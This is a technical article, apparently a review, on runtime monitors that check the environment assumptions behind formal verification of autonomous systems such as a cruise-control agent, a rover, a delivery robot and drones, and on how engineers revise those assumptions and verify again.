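If the monitor accepts a sequence that the Java environment can't generate, the car may enter, without warning, a situation that the model checker never searched. The opposite mismatch is less serious. If the Java environment generates sequences that the monitor rejects, the search takes longer than necessary and some alarms are false, but the proof still covers everything that the monitor accepts. The over-approximation for the soil samples is a deliberate mismatch of this kind.

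Ferrando and colleagues have not proved that the translations agree. They leave this to future work in all three of their papers, and in the two longer ones they give "ideally proofs" as the goal. Their evidence so far is that, in each of the three sets of experiments, an unstructured environment generated from a trace expression led to exactly as many states as one written by hand. This is a useful test of the basic machinery, but an unstructured environment has no constraints, and mistranslated constraints are the most likely source of disagreement.

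The 2018 formula for choosing input sets, which as printed allows four sets instead of ten, shows how such a mistake could matter. For each pair of events that must not occur together, it requires

B₁ ∈ S ↔ B₂ ∉ S

The symbol ↔ means "if and only if". Applying the formula to both 2018 constraints leaves only two cases, a driver who accelerates on a safe road and a driver who brakes on an unsafe road, both at or below the speed limit.

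According to the paper, the monitor rejects a set only if it contains both events of a pair, so it would accept all ten sets. The six extra sets include one in which the road is safe and the driver presses neither pedal, which is the only situation in which the agent runs its plan for accelerating towards the speed limit. If the software had followed the printed formula, the model checker would never have executed that plan, and the monitor would have raised no alarm while the real car used it all the time.

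This interpretation is based on one printed formula, and the software may well have behaved correctly. The 2021 formula uses an implication, which fits the *when* constraint exactly.

An error on the monitor's side would be just as harmful. In the 2021 paper's general template for *when* constraints, one equation for SafeOnly leads back to SafeOnly after `−safe`, when it should lead to Neither. A monitor built from that equation would accept step 7 of the trace above, which it is supposed to catch. The equations printed for the cruise control itself are correct, so this is probably a misprint. Ferrando and colleagues expect compiled expressions to contain fewer errors than handwritten ones, which is plausible, but a mistake in the compiler's template would affect every specification that uses it.

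Other differences come from the design. The Java environment replaces the whole set of beliefs at once, and only when the agent acts or sleeps, whereas the monitor accepts single events at any time. Suppose the agent has received only `safe` so far, and `+driver_accelerates` and then `+at_speed_limit` arrive before it next reads its inputs. The monitor accepts this order, but the agent sees both beliefs for the first time together. This cannot happen in the Java environment, which must supply a set with `driver_accelerates` before any set with `at_speed_limit`. The monitor also accepts beliefs that change while the agent is executing a plan. The model checker omits these cases because of the simplified timing that Dennis and colleagues described, and no EAASL constraint makes the monitor check for them.

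Grouping can cause false alarms too. If the driver releases the accelerator at almost the same moment as the road becomes unsafe, the agent may go directly from having both beliefs to having neither, which the Java environment allows. But if the abstraction engine reports `−safe` a moment before `−driver_accelerates`, the monitor reports a violation. The violation may be real, since the agent could have read its inputs between the two events. The monitor can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't receive an event when the agent reads its inputs.

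The published cruise-control specification would also cause a false alarm because its list of actions is incomplete. It lists `accelerate` and `brake`, but the agent's code also performs `maintain_speed` when it reaches the limit. No part of the compiled expression accepts that action, so the monitor would report a violation even if the driver behaved as assumed.

Engineers could look for all these mismatches automatically. The Java environment and the expressions compiled from EAASL both have a finite number of states, so a program should be able to compare them exhaustively for a given specification. The comparison would have to include the moments when the agent reads its inputs, since several of the mismatches appear only then.

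## What have monitors of verification assumptions caught?

In published experiments, monitors have reported violations as they happened, one action late and, in one case, beforehand. The researchers provoked these violations in simulators, so the results are better evidence that the monitors work than of how often real environments violate an assumption.

### An unsafe acceleration

Ferrando and colleagues ran the cruise control on a simulated motorway with several lanes and vehicles. A Java program read the simulated speeds and sent the agent's accelerations back to the simulator, while the abstraction engine turned the readings into beliefs. To test detection, they used the version of the agent that no longer overrides the driver. They accelerated when it was unsafe, which broke the assumption that the agent's proof depends on.

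The monitor logged an error at the moment of the unsafe acceleration. The message included the rejected event, the arrival of `driver_accelerates`, and the current state of the trace expression. A developer reading it would know to check the assumption about the driver before looking for a mistake in the verification. The monitor did not intervene, so the car could still crash. Ferrando and colleagues do not report how much time passed between the message and a crash.

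They also don't say how many runs they made. Ferrando and colleagues had already described the test in 2018, in almost the same words and with the same error message, so the two papers report the same detection.

The driver in this test pressed the accelerator when `safe` was already absent. Neither paper reports testing a driver who is already pressing it and keeps doing so as the road becomes unsafe, which is probably the more common violation in real traffic.

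### A mast that stays closed

The rover experiment used the simulator Gazebo and ROS (Robot Operating System), a widely used set of software libraries for robots. The environment model assumed that a command to open the mast always succeeds. Ferrando and colleagues made the command fail in the simulator, so the agent performed `control_mast(open)` but never received the belief `mast(open)`. The monitor reported a violation only when the agent performed its next action, turning the wheels.

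The delay follows from the *cause* constraint, which at this point accepts only `+mast(open)`. The monitor applies its transition rules only when an event arrives, and a mast that stays closed does not produce one. The trace could still continue correctly with `+mast(open)`, so the verdict remains "not yet decided" until another action arrives.

Other beliefs don't speed up the alarm. If the wheels finish a turn and `movement_completed` arrives, the filter blocks this event and the constraint stays as it was. In the program that Ferrando and colleagues print, the agent begins its mission by ordering a turn and then opening the mast. It orders the next movement only after the wheels report that the turn is complete, so the alarm about the mast has to wait for the wheels. (The printed program would drive forward at this point, while the error message shows a right turn, so the tested program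 seems to have been slightly different.)

If no further action follows, the monitor never reports the failure. This could happen if a loss of power stopped the mast and the wheels together. It would also happen with a more cautious agent that waits for `mast(open)` before doing anything else, because that agent would wait forever.

The monitor's check at shutdown would not help much, because it would report an error for a healthy rover too.

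To catch the failure on its own, the monitor would need a clock and a specification with a deadline, such as "`mast(open)` must arrive within ten seconds". Ferrando and colleagues mention a timed extension of trace expressions, which a future version of the EAASL compiler could target.

The same constraint can also cause false alarms. One plan in the printed program closes the mast and then immediately opens the arm. If the second command goes out while the mast is still closing, the monitor will report a violation even though the mast is working properly. Ferrando and colleagues do not describe any false alarms of this kind, so their software may have delayed the second command until the first movement finished.

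### Response time and memory

The alarm in the rover experiment was late because of the constraint, not because the monitor was slow. Ferrando and colleagues measured how long the monitor took to intercept and analyse each event on a computer with a four-core Intel processor and 16 GB of memory. The average was 0.68 milliseconds for the rover and about 0.5 milliseconds for the cruise control, in which time a car travelling at 30 metres per second moves 1.5 centimetres.

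On traces of up to about 500 events, the time per event did not grow with the length of the trace, as the theory predicts for expressions that never exceed a fixed size. Ferrando and colleagues attribute the rover's higher average to a slightly more complex expression and to the computer's other work.

Memory use was almost the same with and without the monitor, and it did not increase as the trace got longer. The rover measurement covered only the agent's framework, not ROS or Gazebo, which need much more memory but which the monitor does not affect.

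These figures come from one sample trace per system. At ten events a second, a 500-event trace would last less than a minute, although the fixed size of the expressions is a good reason to expect the same result over a longer run. A safety engineer would also want to know the longest response time, since an average doesn't show occasional long delays. Ferrando and colleagues point out that a rover has to complete its missions with the computing power it was built with, but they did not run the monitor on that kind of hardware.

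### Obstacles that move too fast

An immediate alarm is useful only if the system still has time to react. In *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments*, Aniculaesei, Howar and colleagues tested this with a simulated delivery robot. They modelled the robot and its obstacles in UPPAAL, a model checker for timed automata, and verified passive safety. This property rules out collisions while the robot is moving but allows an obstacle to hit it after it has stopped.

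The robot brakes when the distance to an approaching obstacle falls to

d = v_r·t + v_o·t + b

Here v_r is the robot's speed, t is its braking time, and v_o is the assumed maximum speed of an obstacle. The first term is the distance the robot covers while braking, and the second is the distance the obstacle could cover in that time. The buffer b, which Aniculaesei and colleagues chose by experiment, allows for the robot receiving each position one time step late.

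The proof depends on v_o, the assumed limit on obstacle speed, which was 0.2 metres per second in all the tests. If obstacles can reach 0.25 metres per second and braking takes two seconds, an obstacle could get 10 centimetres closer than the formula allows. The monitor therefore compares the obstacle's behaviour with the assumed limit. When it finds a violation inside the robot's reaction area, the robot starts to brake.

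Aniculaesei and colleagues varied the obstacle's maximum speed and the radius of the reaction area, and counted collisions. There were none when the obstacle kept to the limit and the radius was large enough, the cases model checking had already covered. The robot also stopped in time for some faster obstacles, but it collided with others even when the radius was large, because it started braking too late.

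When the radius was too small, the robot also collided with obstacles that stayed within the speed limit. The monitor reported no violation in these runs because it checked only the assumption about speed, while the proof also required the robot to react from far enough away.

A false assumption can also go unnoticed for a while. In the model, each new speed of the obstacle is an arbitrary value between zero and its maximum. If all values are equally likely, an obstacle with a maximum of 0.25 metres per second stays within the assumed limit four times out of five. The monitor can't detect that the limit is wrong until the obstacle exceeds it.

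Aniculaesei and colleagues compared different speeds and radii but did not compare the same robot with and without monitoring, so the experiment does not show how much the monitor contributed to the safe stops with faster obstacles. When the robot brakes after an alarm and no collision follows, the alarm may have prevented a crash, or the robot might have stopped in time anyway.

The tested program also differed from the verified model. Aniculaesei and colleagues translated the model into Python by hand and left out the robot's ability to change lanes. They acknowledge that the translation needs verification.

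### Drones in wind

A monitor can gain time by predicting violations. Gorostiaga, Zudaire and colleagues (2022) did this for drone missions in *Assumption Monitoring of Temporal Task Planning Using Stream Runtime Verification*. They describe the task in temporal logic and use reactive synthesis, which generates a controller guaranteed to achieve the task, instead of writing a control program and then verifying it.

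The guarantee applies to a simplified model in which the drone moves between separate locations. With A for assumptions, G for goals, D for the discrete model and RW for the real world, the mission needs a chain of three implications:

A_RW ⇒ A_D ⇒ G_D ⇒ G_RW

Synthesis guarantees only that the goal is achieved in the model if the model's assumptions hold. It does not guarantee that real flying conditions satisfy those assumptions, or that achieving the goal in the model also achieves it in reality.

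*Assumption Monitoring Using Runtime Verification for UAV Temporal Task Plan Executions* (Zudaire, Gorostiaga and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a drone searching for a missing person. In the model, the drone must visit every region or find the person. One assumption, written into the model, is that the drone takes each requested photograph before it leaves the region. Another, left implicit, is that the photograph shows the whole region, which is true only if the drone is flying almost level. If the drone tilts, it may miss the person and still complete its plan, and the searchers would wrongly conclude that the person is not in the area. Zudaire and colleagues call this a silent mission failure.

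A trace-expression monitor only checks whether an event is allowed, so it would be hard to use for tilt angles. Gorostiaga and colleagues use stream runtime verification, in which a monitor calculates new sequences of values from sequences of sensor readings. Its output can be a number as well as a verdict. One of their monitors calculates how far the drone has flown into a no-fly zone. Another checks that the drone is close to its target point, with roll and pitch below 0.0523 radians (about 3 degrees), while the camera is taking a picture. It first smooths the position readings to reduce noise.

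These checks depend on the chosen limits. The specification that Zudaire and colleagues published in 2021 also required an altitude above 8 while the drone took a photograph. The 2022 version requires only an altitude above 0, which almost any airborne drone satisfies.

For the no-fly zones, Gorostiaga and colleagues flew a real Parrot AR.Drone 2.0 with a Raspberry Pi on board to record the flight data. They ran the monitor on the recordings afterwards, and its memory use stayed at about 13.4 megabytes. They do not say whether it detected the drone entering a no-fly zone.

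They tested prediction in a simulator, with a fixed-wing aircraft patrolling three locations, A, B and C. The path planner assumes that the aircraft always turns with the same radius, and it ignores wind. The monitor repeatedly simulates the rest of the flight from the current position, heading and wind. It also uses a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a quantity from noisy measurements, to adjust its model of the aircraft during the flight.

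Gorostiaga and colleagues gradually increased the wind to trigger the monitor. On the second trip from A to B, the monitor predicted that the aircraft would miss its target by more than 100 metres. The system then calculated new paths until it found one that would reach B. After the second visit to C, the wind was too strong and the aircraft returned to its launch point.

Here the alarm came before the aircraft had missed anything, whereas the rover's monitor could report the stuck mast only after it had stuck. But the prediction relies on a second, simplified two-dimensional model. If that model is wrong, the monitor may predict a miss that would not have happened or fail to predict one that does. Gorostiaga and colleagues do not compare the predicted misses with what the aircraft would have done on its original path.

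### A machine and its safety design

A model has to match the machine itself as well as its surroundings. *Offline Runtime Verification of Safety Requirements using CSP* (Luckcuck, 2020) checks the machine's side of this match for MASCOT, a system of robotic arms for maintenance inside the Joint European Torus, a fusion reactor in England. A human operator moves one pair of arms, and a second pair inside the reactor copies the movements.

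A planned upgrade would let the arms in the reactor make some movements autonomously. The arms on the operator's side would mirror these movements and could hit the operator. The new safety design therefore sets the speed limit in autonomous mode to half that in hands-on mode, and requires a protective stop if the arms exceed it.

Luckcuck modelled this design in CSP (Communicating Sequential Processes), a language that describes components by the events they can perform, alone or together. The model is about 810 lines long and has 321 states. The model checker FDR verifies that it meets the safety requirements. The tool Varanus then uses FDR to check whether the model allows a recorded trace.

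FDR uses the same CSP model for both tasks, whereas EAASL relies on two translations that could disagree. An engineer still has to write the mapping from the machine's events to the model's, and a mistake there could make a wrong trace look correct.

Using a model checker as a monitor also requires extra computation. When Varanus runs live, it gives FDR the entire trace again after every new event, so FDR would process 125,250 events in total for a run of 500. Luckcuck describes this as a limitation and concentrates on checking recorded logs. The version of MASCOT available during the project did not yet produce the information needed to monitor the safety properties, so Varanus was not yet ready to supervise the machine in service.

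Luckcuck notes that the case study has no model of the environment. A rejected trace would therefore mean that MASCOT had departed from its safety design, not that its surroundings had behaved unexpectedly. In either case, the proof would not apply to the real system.

Writing the model, not monitoring, revealed that the MASCOT safety design was underspecified. Luckcuck also had to assume that the machine can be in only one mode at a time, because the design document did not make this clear. In the other studies, by contrast, the violations came from faults or conditions that the researchers had introduced on purpose.

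### Missed violations and false alarms

None of the experiments on the cruise control, the rover, the delivery robot or the drones measured how often the monitor misses a violation or raises a false alarm. For a monitor based on trace expressions, repeating the same sequence of events would not reveal these rates, because the transition rules give that sequence the same verdict every time. Errors can also arise earlier, when the sensors and the abstraction engine turn the situation on the road into events.

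If the abstraction engine wrongly continues to report `safe` when the car in front is too close and the driver accelerates, the monitor will accept the event and miss the violation. If the engine wrongly withdraws `safe`, the monitor will report a violation by a careful driver. The cruise-control test did not examine such errors because the Java program received the vehicles' speeds directly from the simulator. Ferrando and colleagues list noise and uncertainty in beliefs as future work.

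To measure the error rates, researchers would need an independent record of what happened. A simulator provides one. They could add noise to the sensor readings, vary how the simulated drivers behave, and compare every alarm with the true distances and pedal positions. On a real road, they would need a second set of instruments. The delivery-robot study came closest to such a test because it counted outcomes across a range of conditions, but those outcomes were collisions, which depend on the robot's brakes as well as its monitor.

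Real applications would also show which assumptions fail without anyone deliberately causing the failure. In both 2018 and 2021, Ferrando and colleagues planned to apply their method to a real case, such as a system that monitors patients remotely. A proof that such a system follows medical guidelines would probably assume that its sensors work within a certain range.

*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) extends these methods to a component of Autoware, an open-source system for self-driving vehicles. *Predictive Varanus* (2026) adds predictive monitoring of LTL properties to the comparison with a CSP model.

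*ROSMonitoring in Action* (2026) describes how to monitor actions in ROS 2, the current version of the robot software. An action is a long-running command that returns feedback and a final result. Monitoring actions could remove the delay in the rover experiment if the mast's controller detected the fault and returned a failure as its result. The monitor could then reject that result at once, even if the rover never moved again.

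## How is the environment model revised and verified again?

When a monitor reports a violation during testing, engineers can change the environment model so that it allows what happened, and run the model checker again. Ferrando and colleagues outlined this process in 2018. Written out in full, it has seven steps:

1. Verify the agent in the structured environment model.
2. Run the agent in a simulator or a test vehicle, with the monitor attached.
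3. If the monitor reports a violation, find the cause.
4. If the cause is a false assumption, revise it in the specification.
5. Generate a new Java environment and a new monitor.
6. Verify the agent again.
7. Test it again with the new monitor.

Ferrando and colleagues expect developers to repeat this until they reach a "safe" abstraction, meaning one that testing no longer contradicts. The Java class and the monitor both come from the same specification, so a developer edits one constraint and doesn't have to keep the two programs consistent by hand.

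Neither of their two longer papers reports revising the specification, verifying the agent again or repeating the test after the monitor detects a violation. They checked the same agents with and without assumptions, so their measurements give some idea of how much computation a second verification would need.

### Finding the cause

The monitor's error message shows where the trace left the model, but not why. In the rover experiment, Ferrando and colleagues knew why the belief `mast(open)` was missing, because they had made the mast fail. An engineer who found the same violation in a test log would have several explanations to choose from:

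| What happened | How to find out | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The mast jammed | Inspect the mast | The mast or its controller |
| The mast opened, but the agent received no report | Compare the mast's position with the sensor log | The sensor or the abstraction engine |
| The mast was still opening when the agent gave its next command | Compare the times of the command and the report | The assumption |

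Only the slow mast shows that the assumption is wrong for a working rover, because a healthy mast may take longer than the *cause* constraint allows. If the engineer weakened the constraint because of a loose cable, the model checker would have more to search, and the monitor would not report the next loose cable.

This division works only for faults that engineers can remove. If masts sometimes jam on Mars, where nobody can repair them, the assumption that the command always succeeds is false, and the model has to include the failure. Likewise, if a camera will always misread the road in low sun, the model has to include those misreadings.

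Fisher, Ferrando and Cardoso (2021), in *Increasing Confidence in Autonomous Systems*, also distinguish between failed components and people who behave unexpectedly. They suggest that after a component fails, the agent could use another one or change its description of what the failed component can do. For people, they suggest revising the system's model of the user when behaviour "regularly" falls outside it. That threshold is reasonable for a model meant to help the system work well with its users. A safety proof needs a stricter one, because a single unsafe acceleration makes the assumption "the driver accelerates only when it is safe" false.

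The monitor can't distinguish these causes by itself because it receives only the events that the abstraction engine produces. Engineers therefore need to record the raw sensor readings and the positions of the moving parts alongside the events.

Sometimes the specification itself contains a mistake. The cruise control specification, for example, omits the action `maintain_speed`, and adding it to the list of actions fixes the mistake. The generated Java environment does not restrict which actions the agent performs, so the existing proof would still hold and only the monitor would need replacing.

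### Revising the speed-limit assumption

The following constructed example uses the 2021 specification and the agent code that Ferrando and colleagues published with it. They did not run this example as an experiment. It starts after someone has added `maintain_speed` to the list of actions.

The specification contains this constraint:

`car believes driver_accelerates before believing at_speed_limit`

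A test driver starts the car on an empty road and touches neither pedal. The agent believes it is safe and accelerates to the speed limit. The monitor receives `+safe`, the action `accelerate` and then `+at_speed_limit`. The constraint is still in its *Waiting* state, which has no option for `+at_speed_limit`, so the monitor reports a violation.

The engineer checks the logs and finds that the speed reading was correct, the car carried out the agent's commands, and the driver did nothing unusual. The assumption is therefore false, and a cruise control will violate it in ordinary use.

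Engineers can replace the constraint with one about the agent's action:

`car performs accelerate before believing at_speed_limit`

In the new monitor, the waiting state becomes:

Waiting = (`accelerate` : Free) ∨ (any other action : Waiting) ∨ (`−at_speed_limit` : Waiting)

The test run now passes, because `accelerate` moves the constraint to *Free* before the car reaches the limit. For Java, the paper gives a translation only for *before* constraints between two beliefs. The natural extension is to add a variable that becomes true when the agent performs `accelerate`, and to make sets containing `at_speed_limit` available only once that variable is true.

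The new model excludes some runs that the old one allowed, such as one in which the driver presses both pedals and the car then reaches the speed limit without any `accelerate` action. At the start, both models allow the same six input sets, none of which contains `at_speed_limit`. Under the old rule, the car could reach the limit once the environment had supplied either {`safe`, `driver_accelerates`} or {`safe`, `driver_accelerates`, `driver_brakes`}. Under the new rule, the agent must first accelerate, which its code does for {`safe`} and {`safe`, `driver_accelerates`}, but not when the driver presses both pedals.

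The old proof does not cover the revised model, so the engineers have to verify again. They can predict that the original agent will pass, because it satisfied its property in the unstructured model and must therefore satisfy it in any model that allows fewer input sequences. A trace that conformed to the old constraint might violate the new one, so they should also run the event logs from earlier tests through the new monitor, which takes very little time.

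The next violation occurs when a driver switches on the cruise control with the car already at the speed limit, as drivers often do. The monitor then receives `+at_speed_limit` before any `accelerate`. Engineers can fix this by telling the compiler how the run begins, as they already do for *when* constraints, so that the *before* constraint could start in *Free*.

Then someone tests the car on a hill. The car in front is close, so the agent has not yet believed `safe`, and it neither accelerates nor brakes. The slope makes the car speed up until it reaches the speed limit. `+at_speed_limit` again arrives with no `accelerate` before it.

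| Constraint | A run that violates it |
|---|---|
| The driver accelerates before the car reaches the limit | The agent accelerates on its own |
| The agent performs `accelerate` before the car reaches the limit | The driver switches on the cruise control at the limit |
| The same, unless the car starts at the limit | The car rolls downhill |
| No constraint | None |

An exception for hills would need a new belief, `downhill`, which would double the number of input combinations from 16 to 32. A car on a tow rope might then need another exception. Deleting the constraint makes more sense, because its only purpose was to shorten the search and the original agent satisfies its property without it.

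The modified agent, which never overrides the driver, needs more care because its proof does depend on an assumption. When Ferrando and colleagues explain why its property fails in the unstructured model, they mention only unsafe acceleration. The proof would therefore probably still hold without the speed-limit rule, but they do not report checking this, so an engineer would have to.

This suggests first deleting any assumption that turns out to be false and running the model checker without it. If the check finishes and the property holds, there is no need to find a better version of the assumption.

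### When the new proof fails

The other assumption in the specification, that the driver accelerates only when it is safe, is also false for some drivers, as the simulated crash with the modified agent showed. If engineers delete it, the model checker will find the driver who keeps accelerating and never lets the car brake. In symbols, with ◇ for "eventually", the property is:

□(`safe` → □◇(`safe` ∨ `braking`))

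Each name stands for something the agent believes. The environment model is now more accurate, and the agent does not meet its requirement in that model. Revising the model further would only hide this failure again.

One option is to go back to the original agent, which satisfies the property for all inputs but can overrule the driver. Whether a car should be able to overrule its driver can't be decided by model checking.

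Another option is to change the requirement, so that the agent is responsible only when the driver is not accelerating:

□(`safe` → □◇(`safe` ∨ `braking` ∨ `driver_accelerates`))

A driver who never releases the accelerator no longer makes the formula false, but it might still be false for another reason. The papers do not include the modified program, but in the original one the agent decides to brake only at the moment when `safe` disappears. If the modified agent works the same way and the driver is accelerating at that moment, the agent does not brake. When the driver later releases the pedal, nothing prompts the agent to reconsider, so the car still does not brake. The model checker would find this path, and the programmers would have to add a plan that brakes when the driver releases the accelerator on an unsafe road. The original assumption would have excluded this case from the search.

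Engineers could also look for a weaker assumption that still supports the proof, such as "the driver always releases the accelerator eventually". A model checker can use this as a premise, but a monitor can never report a violation of it. Engineers would have to extend EAASL with deadlines before a monitor could check that the driver releases the accelerator within, say, three seconds of the road becoming unsafe. Real drivers would also have to satisfy the weaker assumption, unless a fallback controller takes over when they don't.

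### Refinement in the opposite direction

Model checkers can already carry out a similar loop automatically. *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) describes a method that generates a small abstract model from a program's control structures. The model may produce spurious counterexamples, which are paths to an error that the program cannot take. The method analyses these counterexamples and uses them to make the model more precise.

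*Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (2026) explains the refinement as splitting abstract states, each of which stands for a group of the program's real states. For example, if one abstract state covers every speed above zero, the model contains a path that enters this state at 5 kilometres an hour and leaves it at 120, even if the program never allows such a jump. Splitting the state at the speed limit removes this path, and further splits can remove any other paths to the error that remain.

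This refinement loop removes behaviour from a model that allows too much, whereas revising an assumption adds behaviour to a model that allows too little. In the refinement loop, Traces(Real) ⊆ Traces(Model) holds at every stage, so the work is finished as soon as the property holds for the model, because it then holds for the program too. With a structured environment model, the property may hold at the first check even though the inclusion is false. Only a test can reveal this, because the model checker never generates the traces that are missing from the model.

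Engineers could apply the refinement approach to the environment by starting with the unstructured model and adding an assumption only when a counterexample requires one. For the modified cruise control, the first counterexample would be the driver who accelerates on an unsafe road. The engineers would end up with an assumption that the proof needs, and might never have included the speed-limit rule in the specification.

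A refinement tool checks whether a counterexample is spurious by comparing it with the program, but a driver has no program, so an engineer has to judge whether a real driver could behave as the counterexample shows. The unstructured check also has to get far enough to produce a counterexample, and for the rover it ran out of memory.

### Learning a better model by experiment

In *Adaptive Model Checking* (2006), Groce, Peled and Yannakakis model check a model that is wrong in places, perhaps because it predates changes to the system. If this produces a counterexample, they try it on the real system. If the system can execute it, they have found a real error and stop. Otherwise the counterexample shows a difference between the model and the system, and they pass it to Dana Angluin's learning algorithm, which builds a new model from experiments.

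Angluin's algorithm fills in a table. Each row is a sequence of inputs that leads to a state of the system, and each column is a sequence that might distinguish two states. An entry is 1 if the system can execute the row's sequence followed by the column's, and 0 if it can't. Rows with identical entries count as the same state until an experiment distinguishes them. Groce and colleagues save time by starting the table with rows, columns or both from the old model.

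They tested this on two versions of a cache-coherence protocol, one with 529 states and one with 136. The protocol keeps several copies of the same data consistent. They deliberately altered the models and chose properties that do not hold. The table compares learning a model from scratch with reusing both rows and columns.

| System | Property | From nothing (s) | Reusing the old model (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
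| 529 states | first | 1,234 | 195 |
| 529 states | second | 934 | 198 |
| 136 states | first | 913 | 7 |
| 136 states | second | 13,917 | 7 |

Groce and colleagues describe learning from nothing as 2.2 to 100 times slower than reusing the old model, but their full tables range from about 1.2 to almost 2,000 times, depending on the property and on what they reused. Reusing the old model also gave a more complete result. For the larger system, it recovered at least 486 of the 529 states, whereas learning from nothing stopped at 174 to 274 because it had already found an error. But learning from nothing gave shorter counterexamples, which are easier to understand. For the first property on the larger system, its counterexample had 90 steps, compared with 211 when they reused the model.

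These are the only figures here for a full loop from an inaccurate model to a new verdict, and they concern a model of the system, not its environment. They also cover only properties that fail. Showing that a property holds is much harder with this method because the learned model is not an over-approximation. Groce and colleagues point out that verification can succeed only once the learned model is equivalent to the real system.

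To establish equivalence, they use a testing algorithm whose running time grows in proportion to

n²·m·|Σ|ⁿ⁻ᵐ⁺¹

Here m is the number of states in the current model, n is the largest number of states the real system might have, and |Σ| is the number of possible inputs. With ten inputs, allowing for one more unknown state makes testing take roughly ten times as long. Groce and colleagues call this algorithm the bottleneck of their approach and try to avoid using it.

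The type of change also matters. If programmers have removed a step from the system, the algorithm learns this quickly because it can no longer execute the step. New functions are harder to learn, since the old columns may not distinguish the new states. The worst case that Groce and colleagues describe is a system that works exactly as before but now requires a security code first, so every old row fails at the first input.

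The method would be difficult to use on a driver or a road. Each experiment begins by resetting the system to its initial state, and the algorithm assumes that the system is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always lead to the same state. Nobody can reset a driver, and the same driver may brake one day and accelerate the next in identical traffic. The method would suit the parts of the environment that are machines, such as the controller of the rover's mast.

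Even there, reusing old results may not help. Groce and colleagues mention experiments by Cobleigh and colleagues, who used Angluin's learning algorithm to generate assumptions for verifying a system one component at a time. Adaptive approaches did no better in those experiments than an improved version of the algorithm.

### Robots that revise their own assumptions

In robotics, the loop can run without a separate round of testing. Researchers synthesise the controller, as in the drone missions, so a revised assumption leads directly to a new controller. Sarid, Xu and Kress-Gazit's *Guaranteeing high-level behaviors while exploring partially known maps* applies this to a robot with an incomplete map. When the robot's sensors detect a new region, the method adds the region to the discrete model, rewrites the specification and synthesises the controller again. The robot keeps its current state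 and task history, so it doesn't have to start over.

Adding a new room is a relatively simple revision, because the engineers knew the old map was incomplete. *Correct High-level Robot Behavior in Environments with Unexpected Events* (Wong, Ehlers and Kress-Gazit, 2014) deals with assumptions that are false or that the user never knew. Its method starts with a set of candidate assumptions and updates it whenever the robot observes a violation. The controllers also contain recovery transitions, which let the robot continue towards its goals after a violation when possible.

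Weakening the assumptions may leave no controller that can guarantee the task for every environment behaviour they allow. Engineers call a specification with no such controller unrealizable. *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations* (2024) notes that the method of Wong and colleagues relaxes the assumptions during operation but needs input from the user if the new specification is unrealizable. The modified cruise control had the same problem. Software can add the observed behaviour to the model, but someone has to decide what to give up when no controller can guarantee the task.

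The method in the 2024 paper tries to recover from a wider range of violations, including failures of the robot's own skills, changes to the layout of the workspace and unexpected changes in what the user asks for. The paper classes both actuator faults and unexpected human behaviour as "assumption violations". This grouping is convenient for recovery, because the robot needs a new plan in either case, but the cause still matters when deciding whether to change the model permanently.

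*INPROVF* (2025) uses large language models to repair robot controllers, and demonstrates this on 12 violations across different workspaces, tasks and state space sizes. A language model may be good at suggesting plausible repairs, but they carry no guarantee until a formal method has checked them. The 12 cases show that the idea can work, but they are too few to show how often it would fail on the violations a robot encounters in service.

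Some revisions change only the probabilities in a model. Epifani and colleagues re-estimate these from observations made during operation, and then check the model again. For the rover, one such probability might be that the mast fails to open. A new estimate leaves the set of states unchanged, so the search should not become larger. But re-estimation can't help with an event for which the model has no transition. Fulton and Platzer instead use model updates that preserve the existing proof, so changes of that kind don't need a second verification.

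### The cost of each revision

Weakening an assumption generally makes the next check slower. For the 2021 cruise control, dropping both assumptions would add about seven and a half minutes to each check, which is too short a delay to justify keeping a doubtful assumption.

The rover model leaves much less room to remove constraints. Somewhere between nine constraints and none, the computer can no longer complete the next proof and the loop stops. Ferrando and colleagues do not report any intermediate checks that would locate this point. Suppose a faulty sensor can report the mast as both open and closed, and engineers decide to allow for this. Deleting the constraint that rules it out raises the number of input sets from 144 to 192. The computer may still be able to complete the proof, or the increase may be too much if the model also allows for a mast that does not always move as commanded.

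If a check runs out of memory, the engineers have neither a proof nor a counterexample, and know only that the revised assumptions are too weak for their computer to check. They could split the task into smaller properties, simplify the agent, or find a narrower assumption that still allows the run they observed. A narrower assumption keeps the search small but makes another violation more likely, as happened with the speed limit.

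Whether the loop ends depends on how engineers revise the model. If they only delete constraints, it must end, because there are finitely many to delete (two for the cruise control and nine for the rover). The last possible stage is the unstructured model, which no combination or order of the listed beliefs can violate. If they replace each false constraint with a new one, there may always be another exception. Adding beliefs such as `downhill` extends the process, because each new belief can appear in new constraints.

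A change to the agent also restarts the loop. The model checker then has to check every property again, and old test logs become less useful because the new agent might have acted differently in the same situation. Engineers will probably stop when the tests no longer produce violations, although this does not prove that the remaining assumptions are true.

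## How is the check made when the environment is continuous?

The cruise-control monitor takes `safe` from the abstraction engine, which has to assume how hard each car can brake. That assumption may be false on a wet road. To check it, a monitor has to compare the car's measured motion with a physical model.

For a continuous environment, *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives the monitor by theorem proving from a verified model that combines control decisions with differential equations. The monitor comes with a proof that it matches the model, while the two translations of EAASL still lack such a proof.

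### All runs and some run

The model is a hybrid program, made from these parts:

- x := e gives x the value of e.
- ?Q continues only if Q is true.
- α ∪ β runs either α or β.
- α; β runs α and then β.
- α* repeats α any number of times.
- {x′ = f(x) & Q} changes x continuously at the rate f(x), for any length of time during which Q stays true.

*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) describes differential dynamic logic (dL), the logic for reasoning about such programs. In dL, [α]P means that P is true after all runs of the program α, and ⟨α⟩P means that P is true after at least one run.

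A safety proof uses the first kind. With A for the starting conditions and S for the safety property, engineers prove

A → [α*]S

in a theorem prover such as KeYmaera X. The proof usually depends on an invariant, a condition J that is true at the start, stays true through every pass of the loop, and implies S.

The monitor uses the second kind. It has two successive measurements, the old values x and the new values x⁺, and checks whether the model could have produced the new ones from the old ones:

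⟨α⟩(x = x⁺)

The check needs to find only one run of the model that matches what the car did. The model deliberately allows many behaviours, such as braking or accelerating, and a real car does only one of them at a time. The safety proof covers every run, so it doesn't matter which one the car matches.

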